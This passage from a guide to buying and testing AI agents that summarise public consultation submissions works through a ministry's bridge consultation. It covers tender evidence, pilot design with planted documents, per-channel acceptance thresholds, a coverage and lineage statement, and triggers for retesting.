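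| Minimum shares parsed and read in full, for each channel | Buyer, after asking vendors what is feasible | Asks a colleague to judge pass or fail from an old log | The vendor can choose a flattering total | Inferred |
| Written definitions of findings, such as "safety objection" | Buyer's subject experts | Two people label 50 items separately | Every count will be open to dispute | Inferred |
| List of log fields, with the right to copy them and a retention period | Buyer's lawyers and IT staff | Matches each field to a question that a court might ask | The vendor may delete the evidence | Open Contracting Partnership; City of Everett |

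Of the templates, the Open Contracting Partnership's *Solicitation tips for AI* comes closest to requesting a register of all the records the data should cover. It suggests asking whether buyer and vendor understand the "quality, completeness, and relevance" of the data, how they will log inputs and outputs, and how they will track versions of prompts and settings. The buyer has to make the register itself, because a vendor can't know about records nobody has sent it, such as a box of letters.

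The Council on Criminal Justice tells agencies to specify accuracy, reliability and consistency but gives no thresholds, so buyers have to choose their own. The Open Contracting Partnership warns that unrealistic demands can prolong a negotiation or cause it to fail. If the ministry demanded that the software parse every letter, it would probably get no bids or a false promise. It chose a threshold of 98% for each channel, which allows for 16 illegible letters out of 800.

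The City of Everett's *Govstream Service Agreement* (2026), a two-year software contract worth $460,000, shows that a city can get strong terms on records. The vendor must keep records for at least seven years after the final payment and support audits at no extra cost. But the clause doesn't list which records it covers, so a city that wants the exact text sent to a model would be wise to name it in the contract. The California Department of General Services' *GenAI Special Provisions* are more specific about prompts, giving the state rights in those that count as work product.

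### The tender

| Item and form | Who produces it | How the buyer checks it | What a missing or evasive answer means | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactSheet, with a figure and a total for every performance claim | Bidder | Looks for the test material, its date and its size | Ask once more, then give no points | GovAI Coalition; totals inferred |
| Log and coverage figures from an earlier run, with private details removed | Integrator | Adds up the rows in a spreadsheet | "Available after award" may mean that the product keeps no such log | Inferred |
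| Dated model version, and a list of who holds which records | Integrator | Compares it with the developer's published terms | The integrator may not control its own product's updates | FactSheet asks about models and updates; the rest inferred |
| A customer with similar material | Bidder | Calls the customer without the bidder | The product may never have read handwriting | Open Contracting Partnership |

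The last item adapts a question from the Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in AI procurement* (2026), which tells buyers to ask to see the product working "in a state agency like ours, not a demo".

"Proprietary" is a reasonable answer if the ministry asked how the filter decides, but not if it asked how many submissions the filter set aside. "It depends on the use case" can be true, so the ministry should describe its own use and ask again.

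Buyers should decide how to score such answers before they open the bids. The DC Office of Contracting and Procurement's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Procurement Handbook* (2025) gives up to 75 points for technical quality and 25 for price. Evaluators rate each technical factor from 0 to 5, and a bidder that doesn't address a factor gets 0 for it. The lowest price earns all 25 price points, and higher prices earn proportionately fewer.

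Suppose the ministry sets aside 15 of the 75 points for evidence of coverage, lineage and repeatability. One bidder attaches a real log, which evaluators rate "good" (4 out of 5), and earns 12 points. Another offers assurances, which they rate "poor" (1 out of 5), and earns 3. If the first bids $125,000 and the second $100,000, they get 20 and 25 points for price. The bidder with the log finishes four points ahead on these two factors, despite charging 25% more.

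### The pilot

| Item and form | Who produces it | How the buyer checks it | What a refusal or gap means | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample from every channel, with planted documents | Buyer | Keeps the planted documents secret | A vendor that insists on choosing the documents is offering a demonstration | Real data: Open Contracting Partnership; planting inferred |
| Share of relevant items that the agent missed | Buyer's readers | They judge originals without seeing the agent's labels | An "accuracy" figure alone can hide omissions | DC Office of Contracting and Procurement; City of Everett |
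| The same task done by staff to the same deadline | Buyer | Compares both with an agreed answer | Nobody can tell whether 90% is good | DC Office of Contracting and Procurement; the deadline inferred |
| Results of repeat runs on a frozen copy | Integrator or buyer | Compares counts and recommendations | The vendor may have shown its best run | Inferred |

Recall is the hardest of these figures to get from a vendor, but some published contracts already include it in another form, the false negative rate. A false negative rate of 4% is the same as a recall of 96%. The District of Columbia's contract addendum requires vendors to give the buyer the means to monitor performance, and lists the false negative rate as one possible measure. Everett's contract uses almost the same words. An agency with such a clause can ask for recall without renegotiating, though it still has to define which items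 are relevant.

The Open Contracting Partnership recommends paying for the pilot. Payment makes it easier for the buyer to insist on awkward material and lets smaller firms afford to take part. The Council on Criminal Justice tells agencies to set a pilot's success criteria in the contract, but only for substantial-risk systems. If the agent will advise a decision-maker, a pilot of a few days with a few hundred documents is usually enough.

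In the ministry's May pilot, staff tested the agent only on 300 online responses, because the contractor had not yet scanned the letters. The agent did well, and the ministry signed. Testing it on a hundred letters from an old consultation would have revealed the problem with handwriting while the ministry could still choose another bidder.

### Acceptance

The ministry's specification made the final payment depend on six conditions. The ministry chose all the thresholds itself, since none of the templates supplies any. Staff calculated the first three rows from the log in under an hour, and the others required samples or repeat runs.

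| Condition | Threshold | Run of 9 June | Run of 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online forms parsed | 98% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Letters parsed | 98% | 40% | 99% |
| Read in full, in each channel | 95% | 60% overall | 99.2% of forms; 98.3% of letters |
| Estimated recall for safety objections | 90% | About 70%, judging by the later run | 96% |
| Sampled citations that their sources support | 45 of 50 | 41 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
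| Runs that reach the same recommendation | 18 of 20, or the report makes none | 18 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

The integrator pointed out that its software had parsed 95% of all submissions in June, but the specification set the threshold for each channel separately. The ministry refused acceptance and withheld the payment. The District of Columbia's addendum gives contractors ten calendar days to resolve an AI incident, but the ministry allowed three weeks because someone had to rescan 480 letters.

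The integrator switched to a text-recognition program made for handwriting, and two clerks typed out the letters that it still couldn't read, except for eight that the clerks couldn't read either. Because the log had also failed the condition on full reading, the integrator removed the filter, divided long submissions into sections, and had the software open attachments.

The ministry then required a complete new run rather than a quicker supplement about the letters, because every count, theme and comparison in the old report came from the incomplete material. The new run found 1,240 safety objections instead of 900. Letters, which were 7% of the submissions, contained 29% of these objections, many from people who live beside the bridge.

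Before the material was corrected, 18 of 20 runs favoured full closure. Of twenty runs on the corrected material, 9 favoured full closure and 11 favoured keeping one lane open. This change did not put the integrator in breach, but under the specification the report could no longer recommend a plan. The ministry accepted a report that set out the case for both.

### What every run should deliver

After acceptance, each report for a decision-maker should come with a complete log and a one-page statement. The integrator's software calculates the statement's counts from the log, and the buyer's staff add the results of their own checks. Staff can verify the statement by adding up the log's rows and opening a few entries at random. If a report comes without the statement, the decision-maker should treat it as background reading until the statement arrives.

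The idea of keeping logs has a published basis. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation* (2025) describes contracts in which vendors commit to keeping audit logs and to stepping in when an agent's behaviour drifts. The statement itself is inferred. For the bridge, it might look like this:

| Coverage and lineage statement | Bridge consultation report, run of 30 June 2026 |
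|---|---|
| Frame | 12,000 submissions (11,200 online forms, 800 letters), matched to confirmation emails and the post room's count |
| Read in full | 11,900 (99.2%): 11,114 forms, 786 letters |
| Read in part | 36: 30 forms, 6 letters; the software could not open some attachments or pages |
| Not parsed | 64: 56 forms, 8 letters |
| Read by staff instead | 92 of these 100; the other 8 are illegible letters |
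| Shared wording | 2,000 forms repeat three paragraphs from a haulage company's website |
| Main count | 1,240 safety objections: 880 in forms, 360 in letters. Each links to the submission and the passage |
| Estimated omissions | 3 objections in a random sample of 600 unmarked submissions; recall about 96% (95% interval 89% to 99%) |
| Accuracy of labels | Staff agreed with 98 of 100 sampled safety labels |
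| Citations | Sources supported 48 of 50 sampled sentences; staff corrected the other two |
| Reference data | Journey times from car navigation devices, 2026: no pedestrians or cyclists |
| Web sources | Agent opened 11 of 12 named sources; the road accident database refused the connection |
| Repeat runs | 20 on the same frozen copy: 11 for one lane open, 9 for full closure. No recommendation |
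| Versions | Model version of 14 April 2026; integrator's software 8.1; prompt set 11 |
| Records | Full log in the ministry's storage until the period for legal challenges ends; legal department holds the final hash |
| Responsible | Integrator for the log; ministry's head of analysis for the samples |

An official can read this in about three minutes. They are most likely to ask about the entries on reference data and web sources, because those show that the report has no good figure for pedestrians and may have missed evidence about accidents.

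For background reading, the frame, the number of documents opened and the list of failures would fit in two lines at the end of the digest. For a benefit claim, the agency needs a separate statement for each claimant that lists every document and who or what read it. The claimant should get a copy, since she is most likely to notice a missing hospital letter.

### When to test again

The results apply only to the system and kind of material the ministry tested. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Ongoing Monitoring and Assessment* (2026) lists events that should lead to a full reassessment, and a buyer of agents can match these events to particular tests.

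| Event | New test | Basis for the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or prompts | Twenty runs each of the old and new versions on one frozen copy | Council on Criminal Justice |
| New or changed filter | Random sample of what the filter sets aside | Council on Criminal Justice |
| New kind of document, or a new group of people | Planted documents of that kind | New groups: Council on Criminal Justice; documents inferred |
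| Coverage below the threshold in any channel | People read the missing items and find the cause | Inferred |
| Notice that a model will retire | Final repeat runs before the end date | Inferred |
| A year without any of these | A repeat of the pilot | Council on Criminal Justice, for substantial-risk systems |

The Council on Criminal Justice recommends that the vendor return to do the reassessment. But the buyer should keep the test material for coverage and recall and judge those results itself, as it did in the pilot.

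These tests are useful only if the buyer hears about changes in time. The District of Columbia's addendum gives vendors 30 days after a substantive change to update their FactSheet, by which time the ministry could have issued several reports from an untested version. The State of California's *Contract monitoring and evaluation of GenAI technology* is stricter and requires an agency to assess the risk before a vendor's new or modified AI goes ahead. The Council on Criminal Justice also wants agencies to have the right to refuse an update that changes the level of risk. Refusing may be impossible when the developer withdraws the old model, so the ministry also needs a way to stop using the agent. The Open Contracting Partnership recommends a clause that allows termination with 60 to 90 days' notice.

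The Federation of American Scientists recommends requiring a vendor fact sheet for renewals as well as for the original award. When the ministry requests the fact sheet at renewal, it can attach its statements from the past two years. If those statements show that coverage of letters fell from 99% to 91% after a spring update, the new contract can name the fault and set a date for fixing it.
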